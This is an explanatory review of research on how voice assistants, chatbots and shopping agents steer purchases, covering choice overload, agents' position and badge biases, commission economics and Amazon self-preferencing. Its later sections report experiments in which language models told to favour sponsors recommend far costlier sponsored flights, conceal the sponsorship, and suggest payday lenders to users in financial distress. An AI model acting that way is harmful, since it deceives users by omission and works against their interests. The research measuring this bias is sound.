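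In the snack-bar experiment, by contrast, listeners were more reluctant to accept a better product. The results could both be explained if people struggle with whatever they need to compare. To recognize the new snack bars' advantages, participants mostly had to compare them with a product they had to remember. In the shipping and chocolate experiments, the benefits were obvious, but participants had to compare the costs. An assistant that mentions an appealing feature and a price can therefore make an upgrade easier to accept without misstating anything.

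Most of the purchases in Park and colleagues' experiments were imaginary. In an experiment with real money, 74% of voice users upgraded from a coffee to a coffee and a snack, compared with 60% of web users, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also had records from 15,585 households that had started renting films through a voice assistant. Afterwards, the average price per film rose by 22% and the households rented slightly fewer films, but those records can't show that the voice assistant caused the change.

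The effect may weaken as assistants improve. In another shipping experiment, 63% of participants who dealt with a voice assistant paid for faster delivery, compared with 40% of those who heard the same script from a human caller. The researchers think people find a rigid assistant more tiring to deal with than a person. Assistants built on language models are much less rigid than the scripted ones in these experiments, but their users still have to remember the prices they hear.

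### Would more options help?

A longer list can put people off even on a screen. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study in which a grocery store offered shoppers either 24 jams or six to taste. More people stopped at the larger display, but more people bought jam from the smaller one. Researchers call this choice overload.

A far larger experiment took place on the shopping sites of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes how researchers varied the messages sent to people who had asked a seller about a product but not bought it. Each message contained the original product and up to three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people viewed one of these messages over two months in 2020.

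Messages with two products led to the most clicks and purchases. Purchases fell when messages had three or four products, and the researchers attribute about two-thirds of the drop to people not starting a new search. The drop was larger for expensive products and smaller for clothing and accessories. One possible reason is that people who see more options worry more about choosing the wrong one.

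This is evidence against long lists, but not for a single answer, because two products did better than one. The purchase rate also measures what matters to a shop, and it doesn't show whether a person who bought nothing missed a useful product or avoided a poor one. The people in this experiment had already shown interest in a particular product. Someone who asks for batteries with no product in mind may have more use for a third option.

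Findings about satisfaction conflict too. Mari and Algesheimer cite research in which people were more satisfied after using a list of six search results than a list of 24, and after seeing fewer potential partners on a dating site. Other studies they cite suggest that having more to choose from makes people more likely to find something they want and gives them a greater sense of control. The right number of options probably depends on how different they are and how much the decision matters, and there is no good reason to think it is always one.

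### Chatbots with a favourite

A chatbot can list several products and still tell the user which one to get. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT grouped products into categories in 71% of its answers that recommended products, and Gemini did so in 65%. But ChatGPT usually added a first-person pick, which Gemini rarely did. ChatGPT therefore comes closer to giving a single answer, although its users can still read about the alternatives.

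The recommendations also changed when the researchers repeated a question. Of all the different products named in two answers to the same question, an average of 18% appeared in both answers for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews, Google's generated search summaries. If each answer named five products, about one and a half would appear in both for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and three for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

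ChatGPT's repeated answers overlapped with each other about as little as they did with the answers from AI Overviews. The recommendations may still have been good, since several products may suit a vague question equally well. But "my pick" sounds like a settled judgement, and a user who asks only once can't know that the next answer might name something else. Users can easily hear of more options by asking again.

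The instability also makes these systems harder to study. Researchers often test a model through its API, the connection that lets developers use it in their own software, because that is much easier than collecting answers from the consumer website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question on the consumer website, then sent it to the API immediately after getting the answer. On average, the websites cited by the two versions of ChatGPT overlapped by only 12.0%, and those cited by the two versions of Gemini by 14.8%.

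Some of that gap is ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers repeated a question on the consumer website alone, the cited sites overlapped by only 26% for ChatGPT and 30% for Gemini. The API may also have run a different model from the one on the website. These figures cover only the cited sites, and the recommended products may have been more alike. Even so, a test through the API doesn't reliably show what consumers see.

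The audit covered only general questions about physical products, mostly in English. Google showed a usable AI Overview in 38% of the searches, so the figures for AI Overviews cover only those searches.

### Agents that choose and buy

When an agent does the buying, the user doesn't have to remember or compare anything, and the result depends on how well the agent chooses. In the invented example, an agent would have to pick the user's best option 85.5% of the time to match a person reading a list of three. An agent may manage this, since it can check far more products than a person would, but it could also have quirks that the user never notices.

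Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, looked for such quirks by building a mock online shop. They showed the agent a page of eight products, in two rows of four, and told it to choose one that would suit a typical person. The products came from eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Because the changes were random, they could work out the effect of each one.

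They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of buying product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

U_j is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus its general appeal. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top row added 1.045 to its score with GPT-4.1, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.045), or about 2.8.

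All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. If all eight products were identical, a model with no position bias would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the product at the top left 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row, where it would choose the product in the most popular position 27% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right side, and its preferences were milder.

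Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the page with a plain text list didn't change much either, which shows that the effect doesn't come from how the models process images. Telling them to ignore position and prioritize price made them much more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. Users can therefore improve an agent's choices by saying what they care about, but this doesn't remove all of its biases.

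The badges also had large effects. The table shows how often an agent would buy a product after a single change, if it would otherwise buy that product 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

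Some choices were plainly wrong. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one was instead rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Newer models generally made fewer of these mistakes than older ones, and all the models did better when the differences were larger.

The agents also divided their purchases differently from one another when the researchers changed only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45% of its fitness-watch purchases, compared with about 25% for each of the other two agents. Some stapler brands never sold. People's tastes and habits vary, so a product that most shoppers ignore can still find some buyers. If millions of people gave the same agent equally vague instructions, its habits could determine which products survive.

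All three models date from 2025 and have long had successors, so these preferences are out of date. Such preferences can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model went from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row, and sales in the study's mock shop shifted considerably between products. The researchers didn't test people on the same pages, so they can't say whether the agents chose better or worse than people would have. They also tested the models in their own software, so a company's finished shopping agent may behave differently.

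Sellers can adapt to these habits. The researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. Its market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share did not clearly change in three-quarters of cases, but in one it rose by 23.6 points. A small battery shop could afford to try this, though the advantage might disappear once its competitors did the same.

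Agents are less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", but advertising can still raise a product's odds of being chosen because an ad usually buys a better position too. Moving from the bottom row to the top while gaining the tag would multiply those odds by an estimated factor of about 3.0 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.2 with GPT-4.1, but only 1.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge raises the odds even without a better position. The shop controls both the order of the page and the badges, so it can influence what an agent buys even when another company runs the agent.

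## When does steering pay the operator, and have platforms done it?

An operator that orders a list, or chooses the single answer a smart speaker reads out, can favor the most profitable option. This earns it more on the current request, but it can lose money later if users notice the poor advice and go elsewhere. Economists developed much of the analysis of this trade-off by studying brokers, doctors and shopping malls, and most of it also applies to assistants.

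### A weight on the operator's own earnings

Suppose an operator ranks options by the score

score = value to the user + λ × operator's margin

An option's margin is what the operator earns if the user takes it. The weight the operator puts on its own earnings is λ (lambda). When λ = 0, the operator ranks options purely for the user's benefit.

In another example with invented numbers, battery pack A is worth 10 to the user and earns the operator 1, while pack B is worth 8 to the user and earns the operator 4. Their scores are 10 + λ and 8 + 4λ, so B ranks first once λ exceeds 2/3.

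The harm depends on what people do with the ranking. Suppose each person who takes B instead of A loses 2. If 30% of people take B from the top of a written list without reading further, and everyone else finds A, the average loss is 0.6. If the assistant speaks only one answer, B, and 90% of people accept it, the average loss is 1.8.

| B ranked first | Written list | One spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
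| People who take B | 30% | 90% |
| Average loss to the user | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Average extra margin for the operator | 0.9 | 2.7 |

When an assistant gives a single spoken answer, users lose three times as much from the same bias, and the operator earns three times as much. Some costs of steering, such as the risk of a lawsuit or bad press, don't grow in proportion to the number of people steered, so they are easier to recoup when nearly everyone takes the first answer.

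λ may look like a measure of greed, but even an operator that cares only about profit can have reason to keep it low. Suppose each unit of value that a user loses costs the operator k in future business. The operator then ranks by margin + k × value. This gives the same order as value + (1/k) × margin, so λ = 1/k. In the example, putting B first earns 3 more now and costs 2k later, so it pays only if k is below 1.5. If users can't tell that they got a worse pack, or wouldn't leave anyway, k is small and λ is large.

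### How commissions move advice

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, modelled an adviser who knows better than the customer which of two products suits them. The sellers offer commissions f_A and f_B. The adviser also gains an amount w if the customer ends up with the more suitable product, because of possible fines, future business or plain concern for the customer. An adviser who thinks that A is the better match with probability q recommends it whenever q is at least

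q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

If A pays $10 more than B and w is $50, the adviser recommends A even when it has only a 40% chance of being the better match. If w is $20, a 25% chance is enough, and if w is $10, the adviser always recommends A. A smaller w has the same effect here as a larger λ in the battery example.

Competition between sellers can remove the bias. If both products cost the same to supply, the sellers end up offering equal commissions, and the adviser recommends whichever product seems more suitable. This is true however little the adviser cares about suitability, although commissions are higher when the adviser cares less. If one product is cheaper to supply, its seller pays a higher commission and gets more recommendations. Some of this shift is efficient because it saves resources, but the shift is larger than is efficient when the adviser cares little about suitability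 and keeps the commissions secret.

An operator that sells its own products upsets this balance because it keeps the whole margin on its own pack. An outside seller with the same costs would have to give the operator its entire margin to match that. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, also show that recommendations can reduce welfare without any commission. They set out the conditions under which a monopolist makes such recommendations for its own product when buyers learn what it is worth only by using it.

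Commissions can also favour expensive products. *Paying for prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) models a salesman who promotes the product with the highest commission. He steers uninformed customers towards the more expensive product, because a higher price leaves its seller more money to share with him. But on a price comparison site, people look at the cheapest offer first, so sellers cut prices to compete for first place. Prices there are lower when searching is harder, because being first is then worth more. An assistant could have either effect, depending on whether it gives the top place to the lowest price or the highest commission.

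Favouring a seller may benefit users. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) find that the effect depends on whether sellers' and consumers' interests align. They align when sellers compete by investing in quality. The favoured seller can spread the cost over more customers, so it has reason to invest more, and consumers can end up better off than without any bias. Interests conflict when sellers compete on price, and consumers lose because the favoured seller can charge more and still get customers. Batteries are close to this second case, since most packs do much the same job and differ mainly in price.

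### Will users leave?

Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, asked why a business that helps people find things would deliberately send them to the wrong place first, much as supermarkets keep milk at the back. Their model has two stores, and an operator chooses how often to send shoppers to their favourite store first. Shoppers sent to the wrong store first can still go on to the other, but each visit takes time and effort.

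Suppose a visit to a person's favourite store is worth 0.8 and a visit to the other store is worth 0.2. The cost of a visit varies evenly between 0 and 1 across 100 people. If the operator always sends people to their favourite store first, the 80 people whose cost is below 0.8 use the service, and the 20 whose cost is below 0.2 also visit the other store.

If the operator sends half the people to the wrong store first, and everyone knows it, only the 60 people whose cost is below 0.6 still find the service worth using. But visits to the less popular store double from 20 to 40, because 20 of the other 40 users go there first.

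| Earnings per 100 people | Always honest | Diverts half, and people know | Diverts half, and people don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite store pays 1 per visit, other store pays 3 | 140 | 180 | 230 |
| Favourite store pays 1 per visit, other store pays 0.5 | 90 | 80 | 105 |

In the first row, the operator earns more by diverting people, even though a quarter of the users leave. In the second row, it earns more by being honest, as long as people can see how the service works. If they can't, it earns more by diverting them secretly. But sensible people would come to expect this and only 60 would turn up, so the operator would earn 80 instead of the 90 it could have earned by being honest.

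Hagiu and Jullien conclude that such an operator benefits from publicly committing to how well its service will work. A promise alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the operator still earns more by breaking it if people can't check whether it was kept.

They also found a case where diversion partly helps consumers by changing the mix of visitors each store gets, which can force stores to lower their prices. Shoppers in their model have another advantage over someone using a speaker, because everyone who joins the search eventually reaches their favourite store.

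### When reputation and rivals fail

Advisers do have reasons to be honest. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an account of Inderst and Ottaviani's work, mentions word of mouth, repeat business and genuine concern for the customer. Reputation works best when the customer finds out that the advice was bad. A diner knows after the meal whether the restaurant was good, but someone who paid a dollar too much for batteries may never notice, because the batteries work.

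In the earlier example, suppose each unit of value users lose would cost the operator 3 in future business if they noticed it. Then λ is 1/3 and A comes first. If users notice only a third of what they lose, the cost falls to 1, λ rises to 1, and B comes first, even though the operator is no less concerned about its reputation.

Some users also stay because they don't think about the default. About a third of people in the American search experiment never reconsidered their search engine, so a slightly worse service would not have driven them away. An assistant that came preset on the phone may have more such users than one that people had to seek out.

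More competition doesn't reliably reduce steering either. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, found that competing platforms divert consumers at least as much as a monopoly does. Platforms diverted more when competing for advertisers than when competing for consumers, because they can attract advertisers by showing the advertisers' products to more people who were looking for something else. Competing platforms diverted less, though, when consumers saw them as closer substitutes.

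*Deception under Competitive Intermediation* models rival advisers who earn commissions and can correct their customers' mistaken beliefs about a product. Correcting them wins an adviser more customers but lowers the commission on each sale. The advisers keep quiet only when the mistake is large, which is when a correction would matter most.

Subscriptions are a more promising restraint. In the 2013 model, platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them, because they lose a fee as well as future sales when a user leaves. But an operator that collects both a monthly fee and a commission still has some incentive to steer, since it earns more from some answers than from others, even if the subscriber sees no ads.

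### Ads that pay for a better assistant

Removing advertising could also leave some users with a worse assistant or none at all. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that offers several versions of a language-model service and chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each. In the model, better quality costs more to supply but makes the ads more valuable. Ads make the service less useful by steering recommendations, weakening trust or making people share less information.

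Without ads, the company withholds useful service from people who don't value it very much, because it would lose revenue if customers on expensive plans switched to a decent cheap one. If how much people value quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the bottom half get no service. Ad revenue can make some of them profitable to serve.

When the company offers ad-free and partly ad-supported plans together, advertising helps some users on the plans with the most ads but hurts those on the middle and premium plans. The middle plans are worse than they would be without advertising. This gives premium subscribers a less attractive plan to switch to, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

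In some settings, limiting advertising is better for consumers overall than banning it or leaving it unlimited, because some ad revenue still goes towards the service but the ads do less damage to it. Cheaper computing can reduce the number of ads while increasing total ad revenue, because the remaining ads appear beside better answers.

The model is a good reason not to treat every dollar of ad revenue as a loss to users. However, it assumes that people choose a plan knowing how much the ads reduce its value. This is plausible for ads they can see, but much less so for a recommendation that leaves out the best pack without their knowledge. Hagiu and Jullien's example shows how much the operator's incentives change when people can't see the harm.

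### Does Amazon favour its own brands?

Amazon is a useful test case because it runs the store, sells products under its own brands and displays its rankings publicly. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record the 228,281 results that 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw in 3,019 searches in 2022. The extension ran on the shoppers' own computers, so the data included any personalization.

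Within the same search, products from Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher on average than other products, partly because they tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. Once the researchers accounted for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the title matched the search, the gap shrank to 3.8 places. Sponsored products appeared about 6.6 places higher, so the advantage for Amazon's brands was nearly 60% as large as the advantage for ads. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell, had no clear advantage.

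Position matters in these searches. Shoppers never went past the first page in 72% of them, and they saw only about half the products on a full page. But Amazon's brands made up 1.3% of all results, and four out of five searches returned no Amazon-brand products.

*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* reports a far larger gap. In more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites, Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher on average than others with similar basic characteristics. This gap was also large compared with the gaps for 142 other popular brands. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because this study accounted only for basic product characteristics.

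Its evidence on timing is more persuasive. In September 2023 the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper, a large platform bound by the Digital Markets Act. Shortly afterwards, the gap, which had been about 30 places, narrowed. Shoppers are unlikely to have lost interest in Amazon's brands just then, so part of the earlier gap was probably Amazon's choice.

### Favouritism or a better product?

A platform's own product may rank highly because people like it. The Amazon shoppers' data didn't include how often people clicked on or bought each product, and those figures could justify a high position. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this and add that favouritism doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

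Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) use simulations and data from companies including Amazon and Expedia to compare two ways of testing a ranking for bias. The more familiar way, used in the studies of Amazon's search results, is to compare products that look equally good. If the platform's own product ranks higher than a rival with the same price, rating and delivery time, that suggests bias.

This test can overstate favouritism if the platform's products have an unmeasured advantage, such as fewer returns. It can also understate favouritism, because some of the measured advantages may result from earlier favouritism. In searches that included an Amazon brand, Amazon's products had about 20,000 ratings on average and other products had fewer than 8,000. If Amazon's products gained some of those ratings from years near the top of the page, adjusting for the number of ratings makes the favouritism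 look smaller than it is.

The other approach compares how well products sell in the same position. Suppose 1,000 people see the fifth result. When it is an outside brand, 50 of them buy it, but when it is the platform's brand, only 40 do. If the platform were ranking products by expected sales, it would have put its own brand lower. This test requires a reliable way to separate the effect of a product's position from its appeal, though not a list of everything that makes a product good.

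The result also depends on what counts as bias. Reimers and Waldfogel call a ranking biased if it produces less than the best possible weighted total of consumers' benefits and sellers' profits. If the margins in the battery example are the only profits, pack B gives the user 8 and produces a profit of 4, for a total of 12, compared with 11 for pack A. Putting B first is then not biased if consumers and sellers count equally. Ranking B below an own-brand pack that gives the user 7 and produces a profit of 3 would be biased whatever the weights, because B is better for both consumers and sellers.

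So a ranking can pass the test and still steer people towards what pays the operator. The definition suits a regulator that cares about sellers as well as shoppers, but a person who asks an assistant for the best batteries expects it to consider only what is good for them.

The result can also depend on the measure. Researchers who measured how visible products were across Amazon's whole site, rather than in particular searches, found almost no evidence of self-preferencing on three of its national marketplaces.

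### What happens when Amazon's brands disappear

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested more directly whether Amazon's brands harm shoppers. They recruited US adults who often shopped on Amazon and randomly divided them into three groups. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group, hid the same number of random products from another, and left the site unchanged for the third.

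In the main part of the study, 1,579 people each picked six products from categories such as batteries, socks and paper towels. To make the choices matter, the researchers gave one in three participants who finished the study a product from their list, plus whatever remained of $50. In categories with Amazon brands, those brands made up about 9% of the unchanged group's choices.

People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They didn't search any longer or turn to other shops more often. The researchers used these choices to estimate how several changes to the site would affect consumer surplus, the value that people get from a purchase beyond its price.

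| Change to Amazon's site | Estimated change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.4% |
| Remove the same number of random products | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | −0.3% |

The first change would cost shoppers about 17 cents per search. The loss would be largest for batteries, which suggests that some shoppers like Amazon's batteries a good deal. Most of the loss would come from having fewer good options, and only about a tenth from other sellers raising their prices.

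Moving Amazon's brands down is the better test of self-preferencing. In this experiment, those brands ranked about six places higher than products that looked similar to shoppers. Unmeasured appeal explained only part of that gap. Yet removing the whole advantage made shoppers very slightly worse off, because those who wanted Amazon's brands had to look further down the page.

This is the strongest evidence that self-preferencing can do little harm, and it comes from real choices and a randomized experiment. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the researchers had completed the work.

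The estimates cover only the short run, since they allow other sellers to change their prices but not to leave Amazon or stop developing new products. They also depend on an assumption about how sensitive shoppers are to price, which the researchers based on a survey of sellers' margins. The participants all used desktop computers and could easily keep scrolling. A typical search gave them 57 products to consider, so most of their options were still easy to find after a six-place move. On a speaker that reads out one product, a far smaller change in ranking could decide which one the user hears about.

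### When Amazon picks one seller

Being second matters more in some parts of Amazon's site. Several merchants often sell the same item, and Amazon chooses which one gets the sale when a shopper presses the main purchase button, a spot sellers call the Buy Box. The Buy Box resembles an interface that gives a single answer, although shoppers can look up the other offers.

Raval (2022), in *Steering in One Click*, studied Amazon's Buy Box for hundreds of thousands of products in several countries. Amazon substantially favoured offers from its own retail business and offers from merchants who used its warehouses and delivery service. The preference for its delivery service had much larger effects on the default price and on how often outside merchants won the Buy Box than the preference for its own retail offers.

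All the merchants sell the same item, so Amazon's choice among them can't reflect a better product, though it could reflect faster delivery or fewer problems with orders. Still, the result shows that looking only at Amazon's own brands would miss much of the possible steering. Amazon also earns fees when it stores and delivers other merchants' goods, and favouring merchants who use this service gives the rest a reason to sign up for it.

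*What's in the Box?* examines a box on Amazon product pages that suggests a "similar item to consider". Amazon frequently used the box to recommend alternatives to its Amazon Basics products on its US site, but systematically withheld those recommendations on its Canadian site. Rival products that were recommended in the United States but not in Canada sold 11% less as a result.

This design avoids part of the usual problem because Amazon's own behaviour in the United States indicates which rivals deserved a recommendation. The 11% measures what sellers lost, but shoppers may have lost much less. A shopper who buys Amazon's batteries instead of an equally good pack at the same price loses nothing, even though the rival loses a sale.

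### What carries over to assistants

Language-model assistants could favour their operators in the same ways, but the public documents describe more cautious practices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed companies' own descriptions of their assistants as of May. Microsoft said ads in Copilot appeared below the answer. Google said ads could appear above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews. Perplexity said advertisers couldn't pay to appear among its product listings, and Anthropic said Claude would remain ad-free.

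Qiu and Mei knew of no working system with a publicly documented auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. Public documentation shows what companies say they do, but it provides little evidence about an operator's own products, which can gain an advantage without an auction.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much a commercial intervention changes the likelihood that an assistant recommends a product. This is the right quantity to measure, but outsiders usually see only what the assistant recommends with the intervention, not what it would have recommended without it. Payment from an advertiser, favouritism towards the operator's own products and manipulation by an outside seller can also produce similar answers.

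The tests used on Amazon's site are harder to apply to an assistant. Comparing products that look equally good requires knowing which products the assistant considered, but a spoken answer gives only the one it chose. The audit of the older Alexa had this problem.

Sales are also a weaker guide to whether the user got a good pack. If people accept almost anything an assistant suggests, as many did in the Swiss battery experiment, a profitable but mediocre pack will sell nearly as well as the best one, and a test based on purchases won't detect the problem. Returns, repeat purchases and side-by-side comparisons would reveal more.

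## Do language-model assistants side with the user or the operator?

An operator that uses a language model can steer people by adding a sentence to the system prompt, without redesigning a ranking. The system prompt is the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts, and users don't normally see it. Researchers can't look inside Amazon's ranking, but they can write a system prompt that tells a model to favour sponsors, then count how often it does.

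### A booking assistant with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of an assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial, and included an instruction to prioritize their flights. Other versions had an instruction to guide customers towards the sponsors, or a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them. No version required the model to recommend a sponsor every time, and the wording made no significant difference.

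A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model picked one of two with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. The paper calls the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, though at these prices it usually cost more than twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows how four of the newest models behaved in this and the paper's later experiments. A range means the rate varied with the type of customer and whether the model reasoned before answering.

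| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brings it up when the customer asked for another airline | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 56–90% |
| If so, describes it more favourably | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| If so, doesn't disclose the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Suggests a sponsored payday lender | at least 60% | at least 60% | at least 60% | 0–1% |

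The figures here for how often Claude brought up the sponsored flight come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives lower figures.

Claude's 28% averages its results with and without extended thinking. Claude never recommended the sponsored flight with extended thinking on, so it must have done so more than half the time with extended thinking off. Reasoning didn't generally reduce sponsored recommendations across models. It raised their rate by an average of 17.5 percentage points when the customer seemed well off. When the customer seemed poorer, the rate fell by 9 points, which could be chance.

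### Who gets the expensive flight

Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro (65% and 8%) and very small for Claude 4.5 Opus.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wealth. The well-off customers, such as neurosurgeons and lawyers, were flying to a concert or a holiday. The poorer ones worked in warehouses or fast food and were dealing with an emergency, such as a relative who had lost their carer. A model that avoided upselling people in a crisis would produce the same gap.

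*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a response to the study on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. A rich customer might pay more for Emirates than for British Airways. That is true of real travellers, but the study chose the sponsored airlines at random, so they were no better on average than the others. The models could still have treated the higher price as a sign of quality.

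### Does a bigger commission matter?

In a further experiment, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website's commission on a sponsored ticket was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

log-odds = α + β × (c_N − c_S) / w + γ × r × c_S

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight to the chance that it doesn't. Here c_S and c_N are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate.

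Suppose the flights cost $1,350 and $600. The middle term is −0.15β for a customer with $5,000, but only −0.015β for one with $50,000. A 10% commission earns the website $135, so the last term is 135γ. The researchers rescaled both terms before fitting the formula to make β and γ comparable. A model with a high β is less likely to recommend the expensive flight when the extra cost is a large share of the customer's money, while one with a high γ is more likely to recommend it when the website earns more.

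When the models reasoned first, β was larger than γ for 20 of the 22 models in the paper's table. Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, and GPT-5.1 had a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. The formula explains only a modest part of the variation in the models' choices, so the exact values shouldn't be relied on much.

The remaining coefficient, α, is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. It is a log-odds in the formula, but the paper's tables list it as a probability. The clearest evidence is the result for Claude 4.5 Opus, whose α, β and γ are all zero. If that α were a log-odds, Claude would have been choosing at random. But the table also reports an essentially perfect fit, which is possible only if Claude never picked the sponsored flight. GPT-5.1's α was 0.33 with reasoning and 0.93 without it.

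Most of these models favoured the sponsors because the prompt asked them to, and the amount of money involved made little difference. An operator that ranks products using λ, the weight on its own earnings in the previous section, would instead push a product harder as its margin rises.

Auditors can miss bias toward a sponsor with an invariance test, which checks whether a recommendation changes when only the operator's earnings from it change. A model that favours the sponsor could give the same answers at commissions of 1% and 20%, and so appear to pass. The test also needs a version with no sponsor. Wu and colleagues don't report one, so we can't tell exactly how much of each rate the sponsorship caused, but little else would obviously explain why a model picks the far more expensive of two similar flights.

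Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

### Customers who had already decided

In the next experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight, and most did so more than half the time. Telling someone about an alternative can be helpful, but the sponsored flight was much more expensive and had no clear advantage.

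The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops. Recent models rarely left out the price, but they left out the sponsorship in an average of 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

Of the four models in the table, Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight when it had to choose, but here it was the most likely to omit that the flight was sponsored. It almost never described that flight more favourably, so its customers were under less pressure to switch, but they still had no way of knowing why the flight had come up.

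### Is this just obedience?

View from the Wing describes the study as evidence that language models follow instructions, which it considers good for safety. This view has some merit, since a booking website can reasonably ask its assistant to show partners' flights first, and nobody could build a product on a model that ignored such requests.

But obedience doesn't explain the results for payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt asked the model to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit, and the user then described a money problem. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, even though the instruction allowed them not to. The users' situations included having rent due in a few days, when a loan might conceivably help, and having just gambled away their life savings,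 when a loan is much harder to defend.

When given a similar instruction about paid study services and asked for help with a maths problem, all the models tried to solve it. GPT-5.1 never mentioned a sponsor, but Gemini 3 Pro mentioned one 39% of the time. So GPT-5.1 could still promote a harmful sponsor even though it ignored one the user didn't need.

Adding the instruction "You should only act in the best interests of the customer" to the flight assistant's prompt made most models recommend the sponsored flight less often, though many didn't stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, and their rates were often above 90%. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking became much less likely to recommend it whether the new instruction favoured the customer, the company or both equally. The original request to favour sponsors was still in the prompt, so the models had conflicting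 instructions. An operator that wants its assistant to serve customers should probably delete such a request instead of trying to outweigh it with another instruction.

Wadi and Ma study a related question in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). According to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), their experiment varies which party delegates the shopping to the agent. Their conclusion, given in the subtitle, is that assigning a role induces sponsorship bias.

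### Repeating the experiments

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off.

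The first attempt at these experiments gave very different results because of three software faults, none of which was obvious from the output. Another language model acts as a judge, reading each reply and recording what it recommended. The judge ran out of space while reasoning and returned nothing, which made the sponsored rate look like 4.7% when the original results implied about 65%. Some models put their answers in a field that the software didn't read, so it saved blank replies. The judge could also see the models' private reasoning, and when the word "sponsoring" appeared there, it counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer. As a result, the rate of undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of roughly 96%.

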